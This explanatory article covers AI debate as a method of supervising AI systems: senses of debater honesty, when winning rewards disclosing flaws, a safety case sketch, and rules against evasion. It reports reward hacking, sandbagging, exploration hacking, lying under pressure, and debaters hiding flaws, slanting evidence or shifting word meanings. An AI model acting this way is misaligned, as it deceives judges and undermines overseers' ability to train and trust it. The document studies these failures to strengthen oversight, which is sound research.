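# Honesty and concession in debates between AI systems

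## What is AI debate, and what does it mean for a debater to be honest or to concede?

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that the supervisor could not settle alone. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue over the answer to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, decides which answer is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hoped that debate would reveal the truth, because each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. It is less obvious whether debaters also have a reason to be open about their own mistakes, and the answer depends partly on what honesty means.

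### Why supervisors need help

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many outputs, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. When there is no answer key, people score the outputs by rating or comparing them (reinforcement learning from human feedback), or another AI model does so (reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF). Both methods teach the model to produce what the evaluator approves of, which is good work only if the evaluator can tell good work from bad.

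Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, imagine an AI agent that works on a research question for twelve hours inside a sealed data centre and sends back something like a research paper, which would otherwise take one or two weeks of human labour. Checking such a paper properly could take about as long as writing it. The danger is that an evaluator will accept wrong work, and this can be measured on problems that have an answer key. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as its only evaluator. The evaluator's scores kept rising while the share of correct answers fell, because the model learned to write wrong solutions that the evaluator accepted.

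Irving and colleagues arrived at debate by considering progressively harder tasks. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves. They cannot demonstrate others, such as a robot's backflip, but can recognise when they are done well. On still harder tasks, an answer may have flaws too subtle for a person to notice, and a second AI system could point them out. But that criticism may itself be mistaken, so somebody has to criticise it in turn, and so on. A debate continues this sequence until a person can decide.

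### The game of 2018

In its simplest form the game has five steps:

1. Both debaters see the question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."
5. One side's win is the other's loss, and training pushes each debater to raise its own chance of winning.

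Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind, and resigns. The debate follows a single line of argument and leaves out other considerations, such as the beaches and the temperatures. If Alice had responded to Bob's first answer with "Wait, no... Hawaii!", she should have lost, because dropping Alaska amounts to admitting that Bali is the better choice of the two.

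The proposal rests on one assumption, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar must keep a story consistent with every fact the opponent might raise, while the opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. If the assumption holds, the best strategy for both sides is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues treated the assumption as something to test in each setting. Later theorists found that it is seriously threatened by obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments containing an error that neither debater can locate. To counter other kinds of evasion, they devised rules such as cross-examination, which lets a debater question a separate copy of its opponent.

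Much of the proposal's appeal came from an analogy with complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute. A judge limited to quick computations can check a single written proof, but by watching a long debate between perfect players, the same judge could settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. The theorem assumes perfect play, and *AI safety via debate* offers it only as an analogy. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that a theory of such supervision should centre on learning.

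The first experiment used no language. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise handwritten digits (the standard MNIST collection) from six randomly chosen pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time. Two search programs that could see the whole image then each claimed a digit, one truthfully and one falsely, and took turns revealing pixels. They could choose which pixels to show but could not lie about them. After these debates, the judge chose the correct digit for 88.9% of images. That figure dropped to 74.4% when the dishonest program did not have to commit to a digit in advance, an early sign that being free to change its claim helps the dishonest side.

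In the debate game proposed in the 2018 paper, neither debater has to lie, because both choose what to argue for and may agree. Under the paper's proposal, the judge should reward a debater that admits ignorance, provided it can also show that the ignorance is justified. Without that condition, "nobody can know" would win every debate. Silence can also count as an admission. In an informal version for human players, each debater could reveal one pixel of a photograph hidden from the judge. If Alice stated the colour of a pixel and Bob did not use his own pixel to disprove her, he had in effect conceded the point.

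### How researchers run debates now

Most experiments with language models assign debaters a side instead of letting them choose one. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used a format that later work has repeated with variations. Two models read a science-fiction story, and the researchers assign each model a different answer to a question about it. In each of three rounds, both models write at the same time, in at most 150 words, having seen only the earlier rounds. Software marks the quotations that match the story, and the judge, who has not read it, should trust only those. Researchers report judge accuracy, the share of debates in which the judge picks the correct answer.

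Each model also has a scratchpad, a space for reasoning that neither the opponent nor the judge can see. A debater may therefore work out there that its answer is wrong and not tell the judge. The debates have word limits because AI judges tend to favour whoever writes more. In early runs without limits, Kenton and colleagues found that the critic's speeches grew longer until it won almost every debate.

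Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer while the judge asks it questions. They assign the model the wrong answer half the time. Any advantage of debate over consultancy should then come from the opposing debater.

To simulate a future in which AI systems are more capable than their supervisors, researchers have to put the judge at a disadvantage. Khan and colleagues used information asymmetry, letting the debaters read a text that the judge could not. The alternative is capability asymmetry, where everyone sees the same material but the debaters are better at the task. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, with Claude Opus 4.5 as both debaters and either non-experts or weaker models as judges. The difference matters for honesty because, when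 the text is hidden, a debater can leave out a passage that weakens its case and the judge can't find it unless the opponent brings it up.

Carro and colleagues kept to three turns a side, with 100 words a turn, and added a rule that each debater must reason consistently from its assigned position. They feared that models trained to be truthful would otherwise drift towards agreement and say the same thing in different words. The rule is sensible in a test of persuasion, but transcripts of debates in which each side must defend an assigned answer to the end provide little evidence of how often models would concede if allowed to.

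Open debates restore some of the debaters' choice over what to argue. In the version Kenton and colleagues used, one player solves a problem and the other criticises the solution; in some runs the solver may reply. The judge votes eight times and each player earns its share of the votes, so a solver with six votes earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25. One of their two prompts told the critic to confirm correct solutions and to object only to flaws that mattered. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) lets the critic declare at the start whether it agrees with the proposed answer, but neither side may switch after the debate begins. The paper compares this with open consultancy, in which a single model defends its own answer. This is a stronger baseline than a consultant forced to argue for an answer it would never have given.

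### Three meanings of honesty

Researchers use "honest debater" for at least three different things, which this section calls correctness, sincerity and candour.

Honesty as correctness means defending the right answer. Buhl and colleagues define honesty as "outputting correct answers", and the honest player in the digit experiment was the one with the true label. This sense of honesty is the easiest to measure when an answer key exists, but it has odd consequences. A debater assigned the right answer counts as honest even if it would have given a different answer unprompted, and one that argues in good faith for a wrong answer counts as dishonest.

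A debater is sincere when it defends what it believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a language model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it to deceive, and a lie as a statement under pressure that contradicts that answer. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest by this measure (−0.60), so a knowledgeable debater is not necessarily a sincere one. The measure works only if the model has a stable belief to compare against. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that honesty in this sense has no operational definition when researchers cannot tell what a model takes to be true.

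Candour means leaving out nothing that matters. Ren and colleagues set omissions aside, but a speaker can mislead without saying anything false. Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, borrow an example from two linguists. John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week, and she answers that he has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but she also had a date with him the night before. A debate on whether a document contains false statements could miss a misleading omission like hers, as Buhl and colleagues acknowledge.

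These senses of honesty can conflict. For example, a debater might be assigned the correct answer, believe it is false, and defend it while hiding the weakest step in its argument. That debater is honest in the sense of arguing for the correct answer, but not in the sense of saying what it believes or disclosing the weaknesses in its argument.

Nejati-Mehr and colleagues argue that what honesty requires of a speaker depends on the speaker's role. A lawyer who volunteers nothing against her client is not being dishonest as a lawyer, so long as she does not mislead the court, because everyone there knows the rules. Similarly, a debater assigned an answer can fairly leave its opponent to raise the objections if the judge knows the sides were assigned, but it still may not make misleading statements. The case for silence is weaker in an open debate, where the debater chose its answer and the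 judge may reasonably take the argument as the model's own view.

### Conceding, disclosing and evading

A hypothetical example shows the moves a debater can make when its position has a weakness. A shop's website uses a short program to calculate each product's average customer rating. Two debaters argue about whether the program has a bug, with the defender claiming it has none and the critic disagreeing. The program divides the sum of the ratings by the number of ratings, so it crashes when a product has no ratings yet.

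If the defender mentions the crash in its opening statement, before anyone has pointed it out, that is disclosure. The defender may then argue that the website never runs the program on unrated products.

Suppose instead that the critic raises the crash first. The defender could grant that the program fails on an empty list but argue that this isn't a bug, because empty lists never reach it. This is a partial concession, in which the debater admits a point against its answer but keeps the answer. *Argument Collapse* (2026), which labels the moves in written arguments, has a similar category for passages granting that an opposing view has "real force or partial truth", and notes that these passages often lead straight into a rebuttal. A partial concession may be sincere and still serve mainly to set up a rebuttal.

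Suppose the critic then produces a line from the shop's records showing that the program ran on an unrated product last week. If the defender accepts that there is a bug, it has made a full concession. If the defender had instead shown that another part of the website filters out every unrated product, the critic could have conceded by accepting the answer it was meant to attack. Giving up a position under argument is different from never arguing for it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), a study of models assigned to persuade people, counts the first as concession and the second as non-compliance.

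There are more ways to evade the criticism. The defender might ignore the crash and change the subject, perhaps by praising the program's speed. It might say that the code "deals appropriately with unusual inputs", which is too vague to check. Or it might claim that by "bug" it only ever meant a wrong number on the screen, so a crash doesn't count. In each case the defender hasn't answered the criticism, and a judge who isn't a programmer may not notice.

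None of these labels settles whether the debater is honest. A defender that overlooked the empty list stays silent out of ignorance. Another could volunteer a trivial flaw to win the judge's trust, then mislead the judge about a serious one. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues describe this as using honest means for a dishonest end.

### Debate without a judge

The phrase "multi-agent debate" usually refers to a cooperative procedure in which several models discuss a question to improve their joint answer. Elasky and colleagues distinguish it from debate before a judge. Typically each model answers alone, reads what the others wrote and reconsiders. A majority vote may then decide the final answer. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), for example, each model is first prompted for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, then prompted to think again in the next round.

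When models discuss a question together, changing answers is part of the purpose. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) examined two-model discussions and found that models switched answers in only 4 to 5% of the turns compared, mostly after accepting an objection from the other model. A model loses nothing by giving way in such a discussion, but a debater that gives way before a judge may lose the debate and the reward used to train it.

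## Does the aim of winning reward a debater for revealing its own weaknesses?

A debater that cares only about winning has one good reason to reveal a flaw in its own case: the opponent will probably reveal it anyway, so hiding it gains little. Hiding it may also do harm, because a judge who sees the opponent expose it may wonder what else the debater has hidden. In the example of the shop's rating program, if the critic brings up the crash first, the defender's explanation that the website never sends the program an empty list may sound like an excuse.

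The case against is that debate is zero-sum, so anything that raises one side's chance of winning lowers the other's by the same amount. Admitting a weakness gives the opponent a point it might never have found and saves it the work of proving it. On this view, debate exposes a debater's flaws only through its opponent. If the opponent finds a flaw, the judge may not care which side revealed it, but if the opponent misses it, only the debater who has it could tell the judge.

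Each argument fits some debates and not others, and a little algebra shows which.

### A threshold for admitting a flaw

The model below is an illustration with invented numbers, and does not come from the research on debate. A debater knows of a flaw in its own case and must decide, before the opponent speaks, whether to admit it. Four probabilities matter:

- *u* is the debater's chance of winning if the flaw stays hidden.
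- *x* is its chance of winning if it hides the flaw and the opponent exposes it.
- *c* is its chance of winning if it admits the flaw at once.
- *d* is the chance that the opponent finds the flaw.

A debater that hides the flaw wins with probability (1 − *d*)*u* + *dx*, which is the same as *u* − *d*(*u* − *x*). One that admits it wins with probability *c*. Admitting is therefore the better choice when

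*d* > (*u* − *c*)/(*u* − *x*).

Admitting the flaw is certain to lower the debater's chance of winning by the amount in the numerator. Hiding it lowers that chance by the larger amount in the denominator, but only if the opponent finds the flaw. With *u* = 0.7, *c* = 0.5 and *x* = 0.2, the threshold is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. If a strong opponent finds the flaw 80% of the time, a debater that hides it wins only 30% of the time, so it should admit the flaw and win 50%. If a weak opponent finds it 20% of the time, the debater wins 60% of the time by hiding it and does better to stay silent.

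The threshold also moves with the judge's reactions, as these variations show.

| Judge's reaction | *u* | *c* | *x* | Threshold for *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Punishes admissions | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Punishes an admission as hard as an exposure | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Punishes concealment more | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Hardly minds an exposed flaw | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
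| Distrusts a debater that mentions no flaws | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

If a judge marks a debater down as much for admitting a flaw as for having it exposed, the debater never gains by admitting it, however good the opponent is. Experiments are needed to find out whether real judges raise or lower *c* when a debater admits a flaw, and a later section covers this question.

The threshold also depends on how serious the flaw is. Admitting a trivial flaw barely hurts the debater, so *c* is close to *u* and the threshold is low. A fatal flaw shows that the debater's answer is wrong, and the judge will conclude this whichever side brings it up, so *c* is close to *x* and the threshold is close to 1. A debater that wants to win will therefore admit small flaws much more readily than decisive ones, which are the ones the judge most needs to hear about.

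In the extreme case, a debater concedes fully by giving up its answer. If that means an automatic loss, *c* is zero, and with the numbers above the threshold would be 0.7/0.5, or 1.4, which is higher than any probability can be. Unless the reward rule changes, a debater that wants to win should never concede fully if it has some chance of winning after the flaw is exposed, even when it is sure that the opponent will find the flaw.

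In practice, *d* depends on the opponent. Developers often train a model by having it debate a copy of itself, so the opponent has a fair chance of noticing any flaw that the debater has noticed. But the debater may already know where its argument is weak, while the opponent has to find the flaw and keep pressing the point until the judge understands it. In a 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the original debate proposal, said that current models lose accuracy after a couple of turns of adversarial argument, whereas people can keep up a debate for hours. In consultancy, *d* is lower because only the judge's questions can expose a flaw, which may be why consultants withhold quotations that contradict their answer.

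Still, in the model the judge can learn of a flaw from the debater itself, not only through the opponent. Suppose *d* is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.4. If the debater hid the flaw, the judge would hear of it in half of the debates. Because *d* is above the threshold, admitting the flaw gives the debater a better chance of winning. A debater that plays to win therefore discloses it every time, including in the debates where the opponent would have missed it.

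### What a judge can read into silence

The model treats *u* as a fixed number, but *u* depends on what the judge infers from a debater's silence. Economists have studied the same question, under the name "voluntary disclosure", for sellers who know more than their buyers and company managers who know more than their investors. They use "disclosure" to mean revealing any private information, good or bad.

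The central result in the economics of disclosure is the unravelling argument, which Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published separately in 1981, Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News*. Suppose that sellers have goods of quality 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, all equally common. Each seller knows the quality of its goods and can prove it at no cost, and buyers pay what they expect the goods to be worth. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would pay the average, 3, so sellers with goods of quality 4 or 5 would earn more by proving it. Once they do, the silent sellers' goods are worth only 2 on average, so sellers with goods of quality 3 prove it too. That lowers the average among the silent to 1.5, and sellers with goods of quality 2 do the same. In the end only sellers with goods of quality 1 stay silent, and buyers know that a silent seller's goods are of the lowest quality.

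In this story, the buyers' scepticism was enough to force disclosure without a rival exposing anyone. A judge who assumed the worst about whatever a debater left unproved would have a similar effect. A debater with one small flaw would want to admit it and prove the rest of its case sound, because the judge would otherwise suspect something bigger. In the threshold model, such a judge lowers *u*. Extending the argument from markets to debates is an inference, however, and the conditions it needs are hard to meet in a debate.

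*Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) gives one condition for unravelling, which is that the informed party can prove any true claim. Unravelling breaks down when information is only partly verifiable, according to *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023), because some honest parties then have no message that distinguishes them from all the others. The defender of the rating program can run it on an empty list in front of the judge, but it is harder to prove that the program has no bugs. A judge who does not program may be unable to follow even the simpler demonstration.

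Economists have recently begun to apply this kind of theory to AI systems. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) model AI agents that can withhold evidence but cannot fabricate it. This fits a debater's quotations when software checks them. But in the rest of its speech, a debater can make up a plausible argument as easily as it can leave one out, and the unravelling argument does not apply where fabrication is possible.

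The judge must also know that the silent party has something to tell. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) credits this point to the economist Ronald Dye, who showed in 1985 that unravelling stops when silence could also come from ignorance. Suppose that only half of the sellers know the quality of their goods, and buyers cannot tell which half. The ignorant sellers cannot prove anything, and their goods are worth 3 on average. Sellers who know that their goods are of quality 1 or 2 can now stay silent and be mistaken for ignorant ones. The goods of all the silent sellers together are worth about 2.57 on average, so that is what buyers pay for them. Sellers who know that their goods are of quality 3 or better still prove it, because they would otherwise be paid too little. Sellers who know that their goods are of quality 1 or 2 have no reason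 to speak, because silence earns them more than their goods are worth.

Judges of debates face the same uncertainty, and a judge who punishes silence will punish debaters that overlooked a flaw along with those that concealed one. Ignorance may remain a plausible excuse even as models improve, because a capable AI agent can pretend to be less capable, which researchers call sandbagging. Bergemann and colleagues point out that a less capable agent can't pass for a more capable one. In one of their examples, a designer doesn't know how able an AI agent is or how far its aims differ from the designer's. The designer tests the agent and then decides how much freedom to give it. Testing works as well as knowing the agent's ability and aims from the start if abler agents have aims closer to the designer's, but if their aims are further away, asking them to reveal themselves is futile. The example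 is deliberately simple, but it suggests that distrusting silence may fail with capable, badly aligned debaters, the ones for which supervisors would want it most.

A judge who marks down every admission also imposes something like what economists call a disclosure cost. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that such a cost stops unravelling only if it is large enough to outweigh the benefit of speaking. In the example of the sellers, suppose again that every seller knows the quality of their goods, but that proving it now costs 0.4. A seller with goods of quality 2 nets 1.6 by proving it, which beats the 1.5 that buyers would pay for a silent seller's goods if sellers of quality 1 and 2 both stayed silent, so buyers still learn every seller's quality. At a cost of 0.6 there are two stable outcomes, depending on what buyers expect. If buyers assume that silence means quality 1, sellers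 with goods of quality 2 speak up and net 1.4 instead of 1. If buyers assume that silence means quality 1 or 2, those sellers keep quiet and get 1.5. Once the cost exceeds 1, they keep quiet even when buyers assume that silence means quality 1. By analogy, debaters might still admit weaknesses to a judge who penalises admissions mildly, provided that the judge is also suspicious of silence.

The form of the verdict may also matter. In the example, buyers pay a little more for every small improvement in what they believe, which gives each seller a reason to prove a little more. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) examines cases where the person deciding has only a few options, such as a consumer choosing between two products, and cannot adjust their response gradually. A judge who must name one of two winners is in this position. If the judge would already vote for a debater with 60%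 confidence, the debater gains nothing by proving enough to raise that to 90%, so strong and middling cases can look alike. This too is an inference from markets to debates. If it holds, rewarding debaters by their share of several votes, or by the judge's stated probability, should encourage openness more than rewarding them only for winning.

### Opponents as a substitute for suspicion

Debate is meant to help judges who know less than the debaters, so it would be odd to rely on the judge to interpret every silence correctly. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied when competition between interested parties can make up for a judge's limitations. They found that a decision-maker who is strategically sophisticated, and well informed about the issues and what the parties want, may not need competition. If the decision-maker lacks that sophistication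 or knowledge, competition is not in general enough to bring out all the information, but it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

Two debaters in a zero-sum game have completely opposed interests. The economists Gentzkow and Kamenica, restating a point from Milgrom and Roberts, write that all the information is revealed if, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known. If the rating program has a bug, the critic wants the judge to know, and if it has none, the defender does. They note that a long tradition in legal thought supports adversarial courts for similar reasons. The result applies to AI debate only if the side that wants the truth known has also found it and can prove it to the judge, which is hard when the dispute runs to hundreds of steps.

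If the judge were shrewd enough, unravelling would make a debater reveal its own flaws even without an opponent. Competition would bring the same flaws to light even with a naive judge, and no debater would have to be candid. AI debate relies mainly on competition because its judges are weak by design. The economic theory that most favours debate therefore gives no reason to expect debaters to volunteer their flaws, since it predicts that competition will reveal them anyway.

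Designers could also reward debaters for something other than winning. Bergemann and colleagues point out that rewards for AI agents need not cost any money and have no upper limit, which gives a designer more freedom than an employer has. In one of their constructions, the designer scores each agent on what it reports about the other agents and uses further rewards to cancel out what the agent would gain by pursuing its own aims, so that honesty becomes each agent's best policy. The construction relies on agents having distinct beliefs about one another, and Bergemann and colleagues offer it as a benchmark rather than a design to implement. The equivalent in a debate might be a bonus for true admissions, which would raise *c* directly. But someone would have to check that the admissions were true and important, or debaters would collect the bonus by confessing to trivial flaws.

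### From good play to correct answers

The most detailed account of how winning could lead to honesty comes from Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. They wrote a sketch of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The system in the sketch is the AI research agent working in a sealed data centre, and the argument has four steps:

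1. Training has brought the debaters close to the best possible play, where neither could do noticeably better by changing its policy.
2. Debaters that play this well give wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. The share of wrong answers stays below a set limit once the system is in use.
4. A system with so few wrong answers cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

For the first step, the developers need evidence that training has found the best strategies. Buhl and colleagues worry most about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain winning moves during training so that training will not reinforce them. Their example is a model that never uses some good counterarguments, to keep people from learning about them. This would undermine the threat of exposure, which the case for disclosure depends on. If the two debaters are copies of one model and both keep quiet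 about the same kind of flaw, *d* falls towards zero for that flaw, however capable the models are. Developers would need what Buhl and colleagues call exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the models are not passing up large rewards. Nobody yet knows how to get robust ones. One idea is to hold one debater's policy fixed while training its opponent further. If the fixed debater's reward hardly drops, that is some evidence that it was not holding back.

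The second step has to connect good play with the truth without known correct answers to check against. Buhl and colleagues therefore compare debate with an imaginary procedure in which a judge assesses every possible line of argument and counterargument. This procedure would take far too much work to run. A real debate follows only one line, but if both debaters choose their moves well, its result should indicate who would have won the full procedure, much as a single game of Go between strong players is evidence about which opening moves were best.

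This works only if several assumptions hold. Debaters must not be able to win with obfuscated arguments, which contain hidden errors that an exhaustive search would uncover but a single debate might not. The sketch relies on a newer format, prover-estimator debate, in which one debater breaks its claim into smaller claims and the other assigns a probability to each. The format assumes stability, meaning that small changes in those probabilities do not alter the final result. On questions where stability fails, the procedure returns no answer, which makes it less useful but not unsafe.

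The imaginary procedure must also usually reach the truth, which may be harder to ensure. Some truths may be hard to argue for step by step. For instance, an experienced researcher may sense that a project is unpromising because they have seen many similar projects fail. Human judgement, or the model that stands in for it, must also be good enough. Random mistakes by judges should average out during training, but debaters can learn to exploit a consistent bias.

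In the third step, the developers keep training the system while it is in use. Debates continue to test its answers and actions, and the developers regularly retrain it on the results to keep it under the same pressure as before. This is acceptable only when a few mistakes between rounds of training do little damage, which is the low-stakes assumption behind the fourth step. Buhl and colleagues cautiously treat every remaining error as if it were the worst one possible, and argue that sabotaging a research paper without detection would take more bad actions than the system could fit into a single project. The developers also use the paper only if it passes all of several separate debates about whether it contains false claims.

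Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues more broadly that safety cases for AI alignment tend to justify a system after its developers have built it. Safety-critical industries use such cases throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. The debate sketch partly escapes this criticism because its argument includes training during use, but it assumes that a suitable system already exists.

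None of the four steps requires a debater to admit anything. In the sketch, honesty means correctness, and the aim of winning promotes it by making wrong answers lose. A debater that is free to choose its answer can avoid a flaw by picking an answer without it, rather than hiding or confessing the flaw. The threshold model leaves out this option. If debate training works as the sketch intends, it would improve a model mainly by leading it to pick such answers, and the model would have fewer fatal flaws to disclose. In an assigned debate, the debater cannot switch to a better answer.

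### Does the honest side win?

The argument depends on the debater with the correct answer usually winning, and Irving himself has doubts about that. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he explained that a debater may be much better at finding evidence for a claim than evidence against it. If the evidence against the claim would settle the matter, the false claim wins by default. In experiments with human debaters that he helped to set up at OpenAI, the liar could win with an obfuscated argument. The honest debater could only say that there was probably a mistake somewhere, and the liar could reply that an opponent who knew of one would point it out. In such cases, the honest debater loses partly because they admit the limits of their knowledge.

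Irving said that researchers do not have a good solution to this problem, and that it also threatens methods of supervising advanced AI other than debate. The prover-estimator format, which he helped to devise, is an attempt to solve it. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026), the format's inventors have since shown that, under stability assumptions, an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as its dishonest opponent has. This mathematical result holds only for questions that meet the stability condition, and Irving still says that no current method of this kind definitely works at scale.

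How discouraging this is depends partly on how hard one thinks the wider problem is. In August 2026 Irving debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, at a research conference called ILIAD III. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, records the 90-minute exchange. Yudkowsky said he expected aligning superintelligent AI to be beyond current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving, asked to show with his hand how far he disagreed, held it high. But he is optimistic about what research could still achieve rather than about debate as it stands. His new organisation, Resolution, is pursuing several approaches because he does not know which will work. A theorem about ideal debaters might be a useful start if Irving is right, but if Yudkowsky is right it will not be enough to make the honest side win in practice.

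### Which truths a winning debater tells

Even if the honest side does win, and the verdict is correct, the debater may have been selective about which truths it told. Holland and colleagues give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, but the debater arguing for that answer also wants the judge to believe that neglected maintenance caused the damage. The debater can prove its case while favouring evidence that hints at poor maintenance, and so steer the judge towards a conclusion that nobody was debating.

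Holland and colleagues study this question in a mathematical model of debate with cross-examination. They prove that a debater can slant each statement too slightly for the opponent to have grounds to challenge it, yet still convey a lot through the slant over many rounds. As a partial remedy, they let the opponent challenge a consistent slant across several rounds, which catches smaller slants but gives the judge more to check.

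If the aim of winning leaves a debater free to slip in information, it probably also leaves the debater free to omit it. Suppose a debater correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe. It knows that one of the inspection reports it cites is unreliable, but also that the bridge would be unsafe even without that report. Its opponent may see little point in attacking the report, since doing so would not change the verdict. The debater then wins with the right answer, but the judge still trusts a report that the debater knew was unreliable.

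## How can a debater evade a criticism, and which rules make that harder?

When an opponent points out a weakness, a debater that will neither concede nor answer the criticism has to evade it. In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI had human debaters stand in for advanced AI systems. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020), an early account of such evasion, describes the tricks that dishonest debaters used and the rules the team devised against them.

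### Dodging the question

The debaters argued over puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*. One puzzle is whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One debater defended the correct answer and was honest throughout, while the other defended a clearly worse answer. The team wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. In the early debates, both sides wrote freely, and even very able judges who spent about an hour on a debate did not reach reliable verdicts.

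Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended to misunderstand them, or called them too imprecise to answer. In one exchange, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater asked what "varying" meant and then asked a new question, which gained it time and changed the subject. Judges struggled to track which objections a debater had answered. Some dishonest debaters also broke the problem down in a misleading way at the start and then made claims that were individually true. Their honest opponents attacked this breakdown instead of presenting a better one.

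The team's first remedy was a fixed structure. In each round, both debaters support their positions with two to four short claims, and each may object to the other's argument. A debater must either cede or challenge each objection to its argument. Ceding is a partial concession, because the objection becomes part of the debater's own argument. If the debater challenges the objection, the next round may be about that objection alone. Whoever wins the last round wins the whole debate, so the judge has to decide only one narrow point. Suppose the dishonest debater says that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. Two rounds later, the debaters may be arguing only about whether there are one or two primes between 5 and 10.

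Under these rules a debater can no longer ignore an objection or change the subject, but it may choose what to cede for tactical reasons. Barnes and colleagues pointed out that a debater with a 10% chance of winning gains from raising any objection with a better than 10% chance of succeeding, whether or not it is sound. Its opponent should challenge the objection only if it is more likely to win that dispute than to win the debate after ceding. For example, an honest debater might have a 90% chance of winning after ceding a false but harmless objection, and only an 85% chance of persuading the judge that the objection is false, so it should cede. The team told judges to assume that a ceded objection was more likely than not to be valid, but was fairly sure that this was the wrong way to interpret concessions.

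### Changing what a word means

Narrowing the debate made another kind of evasion more obvious. In the example of the primes, the dishonest debater might say that there are three primes up to 5 and two between 5 and 10, making five up to 10. If "between" includes 5, there are two, 5 and 7, but the debater has counted 5 twice. If "between" excludes 5, there is only one. The debater can defend the count of two with the first meaning and the addition with the second, but neither meaning supports both. This resembles the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a strong claim and retreats to a weaker one when challenged.

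Here the honest debater could ask what "between" means. The physics debates were harder, because a phrase such as "the displacement due to the iceberg" had several reasonable meanings and each argument had a limit of 250 characters. Judges could not just penalise ambiguity, since honest debaters were sometimes ambiguous too.

One exchange concerned an iceberg with a large air bubble in it, floating in a tub of water. A floating object pushes aside its own weight in water, and the air weighs almost nothing, so when the air escapes, the total displacement (the volume of water pushed aside) hardly changes and nothing spills. The dishonest debater argued that the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. But the ice by itself does push aside more water than before, because it fills some of the space below the waterline that the air used to fill.

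If the honest debater denied that the displacement increases, the dishonest one could reply that it meant the ice alone. If the honest debater denied that the water would spill, the dishonest one could return to the displacement of the whole iceberg. The honest debater could try to explain this switch to the judge, but in practice that did not reliably work.

Cross-examination is the team's answer to this problem. The honest debater puts its question to a copy of the opponent, taken just after the opponent made the disputed statement. The copy does not know which part of the argument is now under attack, so it cannot choose the most convenient meaning. The honest debater asks whether "the iceberg's displacement" refers to the ice and air together or only to the ice. What it does next depends on the reply:

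- If the copy says "only the ice", the honest debater accepts that this displacement increases and attacks the next step. Water spills only if the total displacement increases, and the argument has not shown that.
- If the copy says "the ice and the air", the honest debater attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, because the air does not sink. It escapes.
- If the copy refuses to answer or rejects both options, the honest debater rephrases the question. If that fails too, it shows the judge the reply as evidence of evasion.

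The judge does not see the questioning itself. A debater may ask the same question about ten times and choose which reply to show the judge, so an opponent that answers inconsistently risks being exposed. Human debaters cannot be copied, so the team suggested substitutes, such as putting the question to a teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate. A developer can run the same language model again without the later messages.

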